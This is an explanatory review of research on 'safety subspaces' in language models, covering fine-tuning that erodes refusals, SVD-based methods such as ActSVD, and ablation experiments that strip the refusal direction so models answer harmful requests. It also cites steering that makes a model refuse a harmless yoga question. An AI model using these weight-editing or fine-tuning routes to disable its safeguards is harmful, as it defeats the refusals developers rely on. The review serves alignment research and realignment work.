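# Safety subspaces in model activations and their use in realigning fine-tuned models

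## How safety behaviour is stored in a language model and how fine-tuning weakens it

A safety subspace is a small set of directions, in a language model's internal activity or its weights, that researchers propose carries the model's safe behaviour. In this literature, safe behaviour nearly always means refusing harmful requests. Developers train a chat model to refuse them before release, which produces the aligned model. A user may then fine-tune the aligned model by training it further on their own task. Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even when the user's data contain nothing harmful. If a few directions do carry refusal, one could record them before fine-tuning and use them afterwards to repair the model without undoing what it learned from the user's data. Researchers call this repair realignment.

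### From a request to a refusal

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces its answer one token at a time. Training leaves behind a collection of weight matrices, large tables of numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. For each new text the model looks up a vector for every token, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write what one layer does to the vector xᵢ of the i-th token as two additions:

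x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attention (Attn) brings in information from the tokens up to that point. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add to the vector instead of replacing it, so researchers describe a residual stream that runs through the whole model and that every layer adds to. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer computes for one token. It can be pictured as an arrow in a space of a few thousand dimensions, where a direction is a pattern that the arrow contains to some degree. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine how likely the model is to write each one next.

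*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku processes the request "How do I make a bomb?" It broke the model's activations into features, patterns that each respond to a recognisable concept. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These combine with "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which then activate features for dangerous weapon requests. Together with features that mark the text as a request to an assistant, they activate a cluster for harmful requests and refusals, which raises the probability of the word "I". Claude's refusals very often begin with "I", so the paper uses that first word as a stand-in for the decision to refuse. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a forum post, gives a similar account in which the early and middle layers compute whether to refuse,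 and middle layers write the result into the residual stream.

Safety training usually gives the model refusals to imitate, or rewards answers that people or other models prefer. Both methods change the weights, but how this changes the model's internal representations is less certain. When Lindsey and colleagues built their catalogue of features using only pretraining text (the text from which a model first learns language), they found very few refusal features. They suggest that pretraining teaches the model about many separate kinds of harm, and that later training connects these to general "harmful request" features, which then trigger a refusal. If that is right, much of safety training consists of connecting things the model already represents, and further training could weaken those connections without removing the representations themselves.

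### What fine-tuning changes

The user supplies prompts with the responses they want, and training adjusts the weights step by step to make each response more probable given its prompt. The training objective has no term for preserving refusals, so whether the model still refuses harmful requests depends on how the weight changes affect its other behaviour.

In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a very common alternative that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns a small correction BA, so that the model computes with W + BA. B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows. B starts at zero, so the correction does nothing at first. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, whose vectors have 12,288 entries, Hu and colleagues found that an r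 of one or two could be enough, and LoRA cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000.

### The discovery that refusals wear off

The best-known early demonstrations come from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote a test of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories taken from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. After training on ten harmful examples, the rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. The GPT-3.5 run cost less than 20 cents, and the Llama run took five weight updates.

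Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety, though less. One pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions and answers, raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons, that the model forgets its earlier training or that being helpful conflicts with being harmless, but their experiments do not distinguish between them.

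Two studies from 2026 repeat the exercise on newer models, with the same 330 instructions (under the name HEx-PHI) but different automatic judges. Both report the attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that get a response judged harmful. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained models on three ordinary tasks: school mathematics, dialogue summaries and writing database queries. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on Alpaca.

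| Study | Model | Fine-tuning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 95.5% |
| | Llama 3 8B | mathematics | 1.5% | 7.6% |
| | Llama 3 8B | database queries | 1.5% | 18.5% |
| | Llama 3 8B | dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 30.9% |
| | GPT-4.1 | database queries | 0% | 12.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | full, 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 75.4% |
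| | Llama 3.1 8B | full, 5,000 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 71.2% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA, 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA, 5,000 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 44.8% |

The 75.4% figure may not reflect ordinary use, because the same run also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With 5,000 examples, the score fell to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Few users would keep such a model. Refusals did decline more than knowledge, as Guo and colleagues argue, but the training damaged the model broadly.

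The results in *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) seem to contradict these findings. After three recent Llama and Qwen models were trained on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, their average harmfulness on one standard test was between 1.00 and 1.13, on a scale where 1 is a clear refusal. In a smaller LoRA experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, training on 100 ordinary examples moved the score from 1.01 to 1.00. That agrees with the LoRA row for 100 examples in the table, so much of the disagreement is probably due to how much of the model the training could change. Wang and colleagues instead emphasise whether the data train the model out of refusing. Most harmless data do not, because the model would have answered those prompts anyway. When training does remove refusals on harmless prompts, the model can also become less likely to refuse harmful ones.

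LoRA does not reliably preserve refusals either. In *RefusalGuard (2026)*, LoRA training on school mathematics weakened them substantially in a Gemma and a Llama model, though less than harmful data did. Results also depend on when safety is measured. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) followed four small models through five passes over harmless datasets. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and less common later. By the last pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about where they had started, and only the smallest model, Llama 1B, was worse on average. The automatic judges that produce such scores make mistakes, but it seems clear enough that a few harmful examples remove refusals quickly, while harmless data may weaken them a lot, a little or not at all, depending on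 the model, the data, the method and the length of training.

### Signs that the refusal is still there

Realignment along recorded directions makes sense only if some of the refusal signal survives fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues tested this by applying the model's final scoring matrix to the residual stream after each layer and comparing the scores of refusal words with those of compliance words. In the aligned model, refusal words score higher by the last layers. The refusal signal is still present after fine-tuning on 100 examples, with refusal scores rising through the middle and late layers, but compliance scores rise earlier and higher.

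They also copied the final layer's activation from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the refusal words' lead. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because that activation almost entirely determines the first word. We would expect a figure near 100% wherever the damage was in the model.

Like the word scores, the ease of recovery suggests that some of the original alignment survives fine-tuning. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten safety examples undid the effect of 100 harmless ones, and Zhang and colleagues needed only a single well-chosen refusal. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) propose in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that earlier alignment leaves a trace in the model's distribution over possible answers, too faint to show in behaviour but enough to speed up a second round of alignment. Their experiments found the predicted speed-up. These results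 don't show that the trace lies in a handful of directions, and recovery may also be easy just because refusal is easy to teach.

### Singular values and shadows

To look for a handful of directions, researchers mostly use singular value decomposition (SVD). Suppose someone runs a small set of prompts and responses, the calibration set, through the model and puts the resulting activations side by side as the columns of a matrix M. SVD rewrites M as a sum:

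M = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, every column is a multiple of one direction u, the singular vector, and the entries of v give the amount of u in each column. The singular value σ is the size of the term, and the terms are ordered from largest to smallest. The number of nonzero terms is the rank of M, which is also the number of independent directions among its columns. (LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation because its BA has rank at most r.) The energy of M is the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. When the first few terms account for most of the energy, the activations lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.

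Having chosen the first k singular vectors, one can keep the part of any vector that lies along them and drop the rest. The matrix that does so is a projection matrix:

P = UₖUₖᵀ

where Uₖ has those k vectors as its columns. The everyday picture is a shadow. A stick stands at an angle in the ground with the sun straight overhead, and its shadow keeps how far the stick reaches north and east and loses its height. Projecting the vector (3, 4, 5) onto the plane of its first two coordinates gives (3, 4, 0), which keeps half the energy, 25 out of 50. Subtracting the shadow from the original gives (0, 0, 5), the part that P discards, and some methods want that part instead.

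SVD finds the directions along which the recorded activations are largest, whether or not they relate to safety. If every harmful request in the calibration set is also a short English instruction, directions for short English instructions may well rank highest.

### Three different things under one name

The literature uses "safety subspace" for at least three objects, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

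Some authors use "safety subspace" to mean a set of directions in a model's activations. The simplest case is a single refusal direction, which *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models (2026)* defines as the average activation on prompts the model should decline minus the average on harmless ones. The paper's title suggests that one direction may not fully explain refusal. A safety subspace can include several directions, and SVD of recorded activations is one way to find them.

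Other methods use recorded activations to edit weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) record the inputs X to a weight matrix W while the model processes refusals of harmful requests. They apply SVD to the outputs WX and project W onto the leading left singular vectors U, giving UUᵀW. Each weight matrix therefore has its own subspace of output directions. After excluding what overlaps with general abilities, they estimate that the safety-critical part makes up about 2.5% of the total ranks in Llama 2 chat models.

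The remaining usage needs no prompts. It starts from the difference between the weights of the aligned model and those of a model without safety training, which records what alignment changed. SafeLoRA, a repair method that Vishnubhotla and colleagues test, takes its safety subspace from this difference and projects a LoRA update onto that subspace when the update strays too far from it. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, apply SVD to the difference, then split a later fine-tuning update into the parts inside and outside the leading directions. These are directions in weight changes, and the alignment they record usually covers helpfulness and following instructions as well as refusing, so there is reason to doubt that they concern safety alone.

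### What the evidence has to answer

For any of these objects, the case for using it in realignment rests on three questions:

- Are the directions specific to safety? If general ability depends on them just as much, a correction along them will disturb general ability too, and "safety subspace" is the wrong name.
- Do they survive fine-tuning? Directions recorded in the aligned model are of use afterwards only if the fine-tuned model still uses them for the same thing.
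- Does correcting along them restore safe behaviour, and does the fine-tuned model keep its utility, meaning its performance on the user's task and on general benchmarks?

A yes to the last question does not answer the other two, because any procedure that moves the fine-tuned model part of the way back towards the aligned one will probably restore some refusals, whatever directions it uses. To attribute the effect to the subspace, researchers have to compare it with other directions, such as random ones, using corrections of the same size.

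## The mathematics from recorded activations to a projection

The projected weights UUᵀW come from ActSVD, a procedure that Wei and colleagues named and several later methods adapt. It finds the few output directions that best preserve what a weight matrix W computes while the model refuses a harmful request.

### Deriving ActSVD

Wei and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard collection, and kept the answers that declined. They then ran 128 pairs of request and refusal through the model and stored the vectors that entered W. They left out the tokens of the request, because they wanted to know what W contributes to the answer. Side by side, the stored vectors form a matrix X with one column per response token, at most about 22,500 columns in all. Multiplying by W gives the outputs:

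Z = WX

Suppose we replace W with a simpler matrix Ŵ of rank r or less. The outputs become ŴX, and the energy of the difference measures the damage. Writing ‖M‖² for the energy of a matrix M, the aim is to find the Ŵ that minimises

‖WX − ŴX‖²

The Eckart–Young theorem, from 1936, solves a closely related problem. Among all matrices of rank r or less, the closest to Z is the sum of the first r terms of its SVD:

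Ẑ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The remaining error is the energy of the dropped terms, σᵣ₊₁² + σᵣ₊₂² + …. This is a statement about approximating the outputs, whereas ActSVD needs a replacement for the weights. The link takes three steps:

1. Multiplying by X cannot raise the rank, so ŴX has rank r or less for every allowed Ŵ. No Ŵ can therefore have a smaller error than Ẑ.
2. Let U be the matrix whose columns are u₁ to uᵣ. The projection UUᵀ leaves these directions unchanged and removes all the others, so UUᵀZ = Ẑ.
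3. Since Z = WX, it follows that Ẑ = (UUᵀW)X. The matrix UUᵀW has rank r or less and produces exactly Ẑ, so it reaches the smallest possible error.

The best replacement is therefore Ŵ = UUᵀW.

The recorded inputs change the result. Suppose W multiplies one input coordinate by 10 and another by 1, but the first coordinate is zero throughout the refusals. SVD of W alone would rank the first coordinate highest, while SVD of WX ignores it. Wei and colleagues contrast ActSVD with two compression methods that only partly account for the data. One scales the columns of W by the typical size of their inputs, and the other scales its rows by how sensitive the model's loss is to them. Neither method accounts for which inputs occur together.

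Llama 2 has seven such matrices in every layer, so the 32 layers of the 7B model have 224 separate subspaces. Wei and colleagues edited the layers in order, recomputing the layer's outputs after each edit.

### Taking out what ordinary answers use

A refusal is also a piece of fluent English, so UUᵀW keeps whatever W contributes to grammar and word choice along with anything peculiar to refusing. To separate the two, Wei and colleagues repeated the procedure on ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, after filtering out examples with safety-related phrases. That gives one projection from refusals, Πs, and one from ordinary answers, Πu. They combined them as

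ΔW = (I − Πu) Πs W

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The formula reads from right to left. W produces an output, Πs keeps the part along the leading refusal directions, and I − Πu discards whatever lies along the leading ordinary directions. To test the result, Wei and colleagues subtracted ΔW from W and measured how often the model still refused.

In their notation, rᵘ and rˢ count the directions each projection removes, not the ones it keeps. With rᵘ = 4,000 and rˢ = 4,090 in a 4,096-dimensional space, Πu keeps 96 directions and Πs keeps 6. ΔW then has rank at most 6, so it can be written as a LoRA correction. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) uses the same construction but stores activations as rows, so right singular vectors replace the left ones.

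Wei and colleagues also measured how far the two sets of directions overlap:

φ = ‖UuᵀUs‖² / (the smaller of the two ranks)

Uu and Us contain the directions that Πu and Πs keep. The score is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. With 100 directions on each side, the measured overlap was lower in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices. For scale, two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would score about 0.02.

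### A worked example

Take a weight matrix with only two outputs, and record four response tokens from refusals and four from ordinary answers:

| | Refusals | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Output 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Output 1 behaves identically in both kinds of text. Output 2 is active only in refusals.

The two refusal rows are at right angles, since 4 − 4 + 4 − 4 = 0, so the singular values are the lengths of the rows, 8 and 2. The singular vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The energies are 64 and 4, so the first direction has 94% of the total.

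If r = 1, ActSVD keeps output 1 and discards output 2. By the theorem's standard this is a good replacement, with an error of 4 out of 68. But output 2 is the only output that distinguishes refusals from other text, so the "safety subspace" contains only the direction that every answer uses.

The ordinary answers have a single direction, (1, 0), so Πu keeps output 1 and I − Πu keeps output 2. If Πs keeps both refusal directions, (I − Πu)Πs keeps only output 2, which is the correct result. If Πs keeps only the larger one, the combined matrix is zero, because I − Πu removes everything that Πs kept. The combined matrix can keep a small refusal direction only if Πs keeps enough directions to include it.

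In practice, the two subspaces are usually at an oblique angle, so the order of the factors matters. Suppose the only refusal direction lies halfway between the two outputs, at (1, 1)/√2, while the ordinary direction is still (1, 0). Πs turns an ordinary output of (2, 0) into (1, 1), and I − Πu turns that into (0, 1), so subtracting ΔW changes the output from (2, 0) to (2, −1). What the formula removes has no component along the ordinary directions, but removing it can still change ordinary outputs. The reverse order, Πs(I − Πu), would leave ordinary outputs unchanged, but what it removed from other outputs could have a component along the ordinary directions.

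### Decomposing differences

Subtracting activations before decomposing them is another way to cancel what refusals share with other text. The simplest version is the refusal direction, which is the difference between two average activations and needs no SVD. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it answered, whereas *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* groups prompts by whether the model should decline. The choice affects what the direction measures, because a harmful request that the model answers would be grouped with the answered prompts in the first paper but with the prompts it should decline in the second.

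In the worked example, the difference of means is zero, so it gives no direction. Both groups average (4, 0) because output 2 is positive as often as it is negative. Subtracting token by token instead gives the differences (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Applying SVD to these differences gives the direction (0, 1), their only singular vector with a nonzero singular value.

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, use paired differences of this kind to find a subspace for toxic language. They used sentence pairs that Lee and colleagues had built earlier, each matching a non-toxic sentence from Wikipedia text with a generated toxic counterpart, and assumed that the activations of a pair have this form:

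toxic: x⁺ = a⁺μ + Bf + Cg + noise

non-toxic: x⁻ = a⁻μ + Cg + noise

The vector μ stands for what nearly all text has in common, Cg for the shared context of the pair, and Bf for the toxic part. The k columns of B are the toxic directions the method tries to recover. Subtraction cancels Cg, and projecting out μ removes the μ term, so only Bf and noise remain. With no noise, SVD would recover the toxic subspace exactly, apart from any component along μ. With noise, the error is at most a constant times the size of the noise divided by the k-th singular value of the toxic part, so weak directions are the hardest to recover.

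The main assumption is that the context cancels. This is plausible when one sentence is a toxic rewriting of the other, but much less plausible for a request to build a weapon and a request for a recipe, which differ in topic, vocabulary and usually length. Even in Uppaal and colleagues' matched pairs, the context didn't cancel completely. In GPT-2, the first two singular vectors corresponded mostly to toxic words, but the third and fourth corresponded to general topics such as news and politics.

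SVD is also insensitive to the sign of each difference, because negating a column doesn't change the singular vectors in U. The method therefore still worked when Uppaal and colleagues swapped the labels on half their pairs. However, the subspace doesn't show which way along a direction is safe.

*Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) extends the idea across layers. It applies SVD to differences at each layer, selects directions by their overlap with toxic vocabulary, and merges them into one subspace for the whole model. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as sums of more recognisable features, and builds the subspace from features that differ between safe and unsafe behaviour. It does this instead of decomposing raw activations, on the grounds that they mix many meanings.

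In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in a study of guard models, which screen requests before another model receives them. They subtract the harmful average from the activations on harmful prompts and the benign average from those on benign prompts. They then stack the results with 32 copies of the difference between the averages, each multiplied by 5. The copies add 800 times the squared length of that difference to the energy along its direction, which practically guarantees that this direction ranks first.

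The first of the top 32 directions fits Hossain and colleagues' description of them as the ones that best discriminate between harmful and benign prompts. The other 31 come almost entirely from activations whose class averages have been set to zero, so they mostly reflect how prompts within a class differ. The calibration set contains only 38 different harmful prompts and 20 benign ones, which give at most 57 independent directions, and the subspace keeps more than half of them.

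### Decomposing the effect of safety training

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, decompose the change that safety training makes to a model's activations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further on 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts. The harmful ones included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. At each layer they recorded the activation at the first generated token, x before the training and x′ after it. They then fitted

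x′ ≈ Ax + b

choosing the matrix A and the vector b that make the average squared error smallest. (Pan and colleagues write W for this matrix, but it is a summary of how activations changed and not one of the model's weights.) If training had changed nothing, A would equal I and b would be zero. The difference A − I therefore describes how the change depends on the original activation, and its SVD gives the subspace:

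A − I = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term adds an amount along u proportional to the original activation's component along v. Pan and colleagues keep the right singular vectors, v, so their directions describe which parts of the original activation determine the change. ActSVD keeps left singular vectors, which describe what a weight matrix adds to its output. The two kinds of direction can differ even within the same layer.

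This construction has the advantage of needing no matched pairs, and it can return several directions where a difference of means returns one. Their experiments, which a later section covers, link the largest direction to refusal and some smaller ones to particular styles of jailbreak. But the construction leaves out several things that could matter for safety:

- Any shift that is the same for every prompt goes into b, and the SVD of A − I doesn't include it.
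- Pan and colleagues point out that abilities the model already had, such as recognising toxic content, may need no change and so leave no trace. If safety training mostly connects existing representations to refusal, as Lindsey and colleagues' work suggests, this could be a large omission.
- The starting model had already been through safety training. The subspace therefore describes an extra round of training against jailbreaks, and the original alignment may have used other directions.

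The 2,600 prompts may also be too few to determine A. Activations in this model have 4,096 entries, so each row of A, with its entry in b, contains 4,097 unknowns. If each prompt supplies one activation, many choices of A fit the data perfectly, and the singular vectors depend partly on which one the software returns.

Pan and colleagues offer a proof that every direction in their subspace helps the training objective. They argue that a useless direction could be removed without affecting performance, which would contradict the assumption that training had converged. I don't think this is a contradiction, because a model with a useless direction can score just as well as one without it. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given direction has any effect.

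### Where the zero point lies

The methods also differ in the point from which they measure activations, the tokens they read and the number of directions they keep.

| Study | Matrix decomposed | Zero point | Tokens | Directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | outputs on refusals and, separately, on ordinary answers | the zero vector | response tokens | 6 or 96 for safety in the best 7B settings |
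| Uppaal and colleagues | toxic minus non-toxic activations | common direction μ projected out | one vector per sentence | 2 in GPT-2, 10 in larger models |
| Hossain and colleagues | activations plus copies of the mean difference | the average of each class | last token of the prompt | 32 |
| Pan and colleagues | A − I | constant shift b fitted separately | first generated token | enough to reach a chosen share of energy |

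Energy measures distance from the zero vector, which Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue is a poor reference point. Typical activations lie far from zero, and the normal level of a behaviour is rarely "none". The effect on SVD follows from an identity. For n activations xᵢ with average m,

Σ‖xᵢ‖² = n‖m‖² + Σ‖xᵢ − m‖²

If the average is long compared with the spread around it, the first term dominates and the first singular vector points almost exactly along m, whatever the prompts are about. Uppaal and colleagues found this in GPT-2, where the average and the top singular vector overlapped almost perfectly for both toxic and non-toxic text. ActSVD does not subtract the average, so its leading safety direction is probably close to the average output. That would explain why removing this one direction badly damaged general ability in Wei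 and colleagues' experiments.

Uppaal and colleagues tested the effect of centring by editing GPT-2 with and without projecting out μ. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better, rose from 29.7 before editing to 32.5 with the centred edit and to 94.9 with the uncentred one. The uncentred edit left the model writing nonsense but gave a lower toxicity score than the centred edit (9.9% against 26.8%), so comparing the edits on toxicity alone would have been misleading.

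Centring can also remove the signal. In the worked example, subtracting the average refusal output, (4, 0), works because it clears output 1 and leaves output 2 intact. If output 2 were 1 in every refusal, the average would be (4, 1), and subtracting it would leave nothing. Subtracting the average output on ordinary text, (4, 0), would preserve the refusal direction. A refusal signal that is constant across refusals survives centring only if the reference point comes from other text.

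*LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a repair method built on ActSVD, standardises each column of WX before the decomposition by subtracting the mean of that token's outputs and dividing by their standard deviation. This stops tokens with large outputs from dominating, but it generally doesn't remove a direction that all the tokens share. The resulting UUᵀ is the best projection for the standardised outputs, but UUᵀW is no longer guaranteed to be the best replacement for W on the original outputs.

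### Which tokens to read

Once a model has written "I'm sorry, but", its refusal is largely settled, so activations from later response tokens may reflect the wording of the refusal more than the decision to refuse. Wei and colleagues compared a calibration set of full refusals with one containing only the opening judgement. The two sets gave similar results for identifying individual safety-critical weights, which is some evidence that the rest of the response adds little.

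Studies of refusal directions usually take activations from the prompt instead. Chat templates add several formatting tokens after the user's last word. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* found that models refuse much less when these tokens are deleted, then compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. It concludes that the earlier position mainly encodes whether the request is harmful, and the later one whether the model will refuse. The same subtraction can therefore produce a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction, depending on the token position used.

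No token position is standard, even for refusal. *COSMIC* (2025) computes a difference of means at every layer for each of the last five template tokens, then selects among the candidates. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reads the last token in Qwen3-8B but the fifth from last in Llama-3.1-8B.

Activations recorded at the end of the instruction can mislead, because different prompts end in different tokens. If harmful prompts end in a full stop more often than harmless ones, a difference of means will partly measure whether a prompt ends in a full stop. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) built a harm direction at the instruction's last token for each of 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the identity of that token explained how strongly a prompt scored on the direction. Recording at a template token that is identical in every prompt avoids this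 problem, though the activation there still carries information from the earlier text.

### How many directions to keep

A common rule is to keep the smallest number k of directions that reaches a chosen share τ of the energy:

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) ≥ τ

Pan and colleagues use the energy share to measure how many dimensions the effect of safety training has. This rule is risky for an uncentred matrix like the one in ActSVD. In the worked example, a 90% threshold keeps one direction and makes the combined projection zero, while a 95% threshold keeps two and the combined projection recovers the refusal direction. Zhou and colleagues replace the energy share with an entropy-based measure, but this too depends only on the singular values, which contain no information about what a direction does.

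An older way to choose the number of directions is to plot the singular values and look for the point where they level off. Uppaal and colleagues consider this subjective and unreliable in high dimensions. They instead used a statistical estimator, which most often gave two or three directions per layer, and then tuned the number by cross-validation. They note that the estimator is designed to find the best low-rank approximation to the data, which isn't necessarily the subspace that carries toxicity.

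Choosing by results addresses that problem more directly. Wei and colleagues tried many combinations of ranks and looked for those that removed refusals while preserving accuracy on general tasks. Their best settings for the 7B model kept 6 or 96 safety directions and between 16 and 646 ordinary ones. These settings performed similarly despite their differences, which suggests that the data don't determine a single true dimension. A search like this also tends to overstate how well the best settings work if researchers use the same test prompts to choose and evaluate them.

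### What the theorem guarantees

By the Eckart–Young theorem, replacing W with any other matrix of rank r or less would change its outputs on the recorded inputs at least as much. If the discarded singular values are small, the change is small. The guarantee applies to the sum of squared changes in one matrix's outputs, so it does not directly limit the change in the model's answers. Later layers may depend heavily on a small component. In the worked example, 6% of the energy held everything specific to refusal. The guarantee also covers only the calibration set. If the recorded inputs leave some input directions unused, other matrices do equally well on those inputs but behave differently on new prompts.

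Nothing in the theorem implies that the directions cause safe behaviour. Establishing cause requires changing them and watching what the model does.

SVD ranks the components of WX by size, not by their influence on safety, so the principal components can also capture general ability. In the worked example, output 1 comes first even though it contributes nothing specific to refusal. Zhou and colleagues argue otherwise in an appendix. They divide the effect of safety training into a part that makes the model safe and a part that suppresses general ability, and reason that the second part cannot become a principal component because it has no influence on safety.

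The combined projection is a sensible response to this problem, but it has no optimality theorem of its own and depends on how much the ordinary calibration set covers. If that set contains no code, directions the model needs for code can pass through I − Πu and be labelled as safety directions.

Fine-tuning replaces W with a new matrix W′, and changes in earlier layers replace the inputs X with X′. Eckart–Young does not relate the leading directions of W′X′ to those of WX, but the perturbation theorems behind Uppaal and colleagues' error bound do. They imply that if fine-tuning changes the outputs by much less than the gap between σᵣ and σᵣ₊₁, the leading subspace can rotate only slightly. When the singular values decline gradually, that gap is small and this guarantee is weak. Even an unchanged subspace may no longer influence refusal if fine-tuning has made later layers insensitive to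 it.

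## Experiments that remove or add directions in an aligned model

Researchers test whether refusals depend on a direction by changing a model's activations along it, without further training, and comparing the answers before and after. Ablation subtracts each activation's projection onto the direction, leaving no component along it. If the model then answers harmful requests, its refusals depended on that direction. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations. If the model then declines harmless requests, the direction is enough to produce a refusal.

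### Removing parts of the weights

Wei and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on the weights of Llama 2 chat models. From each matrix they subtracted ΔW, the part that matters for refusals after excluding the directions that ordinary answers use. They sent the 7B model 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the usual refusal phrases. The unedited model refused every request. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks (under 2.5%) was enough to stop the model from refusing reliably. In one case the attack success rate rose to 71% in ordinary use and to more than 90% under two kinds of deliberate attack, while average accuracy on six general tasks stayed at 0.58.

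Without the precaution of sparing ordinary answers, however, removing only the top-ranked safety direction from each matrix lowered accuracy from 0.58 to 0.38. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the six tasks offer two possible answers and three offer four. The edited model had therefore lost practically everything the tasks measure. As with Uppaal and colleagues' uncentred edit, this damage also distorts the safety measure, because a model that writes nonsense rarely writes "I'm sorry" and so counts as successfully attacked.

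In a parallel experiment, Wei and colleagues set individual weights to zero. Removing under 3% of them raised attack success to nearly 100%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. The margin over guessing matters here too, because a drop in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.5 would remove about two fifths of it.

Wei and colleagues also tried to find the safety-critical parts of the model from its activations. In more than half of the attention heads (the units that make up an attention step), a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But removing the best-scoring heads stopped fewer refusals than removing the weights their own method selected, for the same loss in the model's accuracy. Information about harm is evidently present in many places that refusals don't depend on.

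The overlap between safety and general ability varies by layer and by type of weight matrix. Wei and colleagues compared the 5% of weights most important for refusals with the 5% most important for ordinary answers. They measured overlap as the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Overlap rose sharply in certain layers and was lower in the MLP matrices than in attention, as it was for the subspaces. A correction confined to MLP matrices might therefore disturb general ability less, though Wei and colleagues did not test one.

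### One direction in 13 models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports a simpler intervention on 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed many candidate differences of means. They kept the one that best removed refusals when ablated and best produced them when added, with little other change in behaviour. The models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests before ablation and answered many of them after it. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

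Side effects on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics were small. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. TruthfulQA's questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to topics that models refuse. The direction therefore affects at least some behaviour besides outright refusal.

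A less noticed result concerns the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Arditi and colleagues built the ablation into the weights and measured attack success on 159 harmful requests:

| Edited model | Without system prompt | With default system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8% | 79.2% |

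Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, although further tests suggested that its wording does not fully explain the difference between the model families. With this prompt, the edited Llama 2 models still refused most requests even though they could no longer represent the refusal direction, so they must have had another way to produce refusals.

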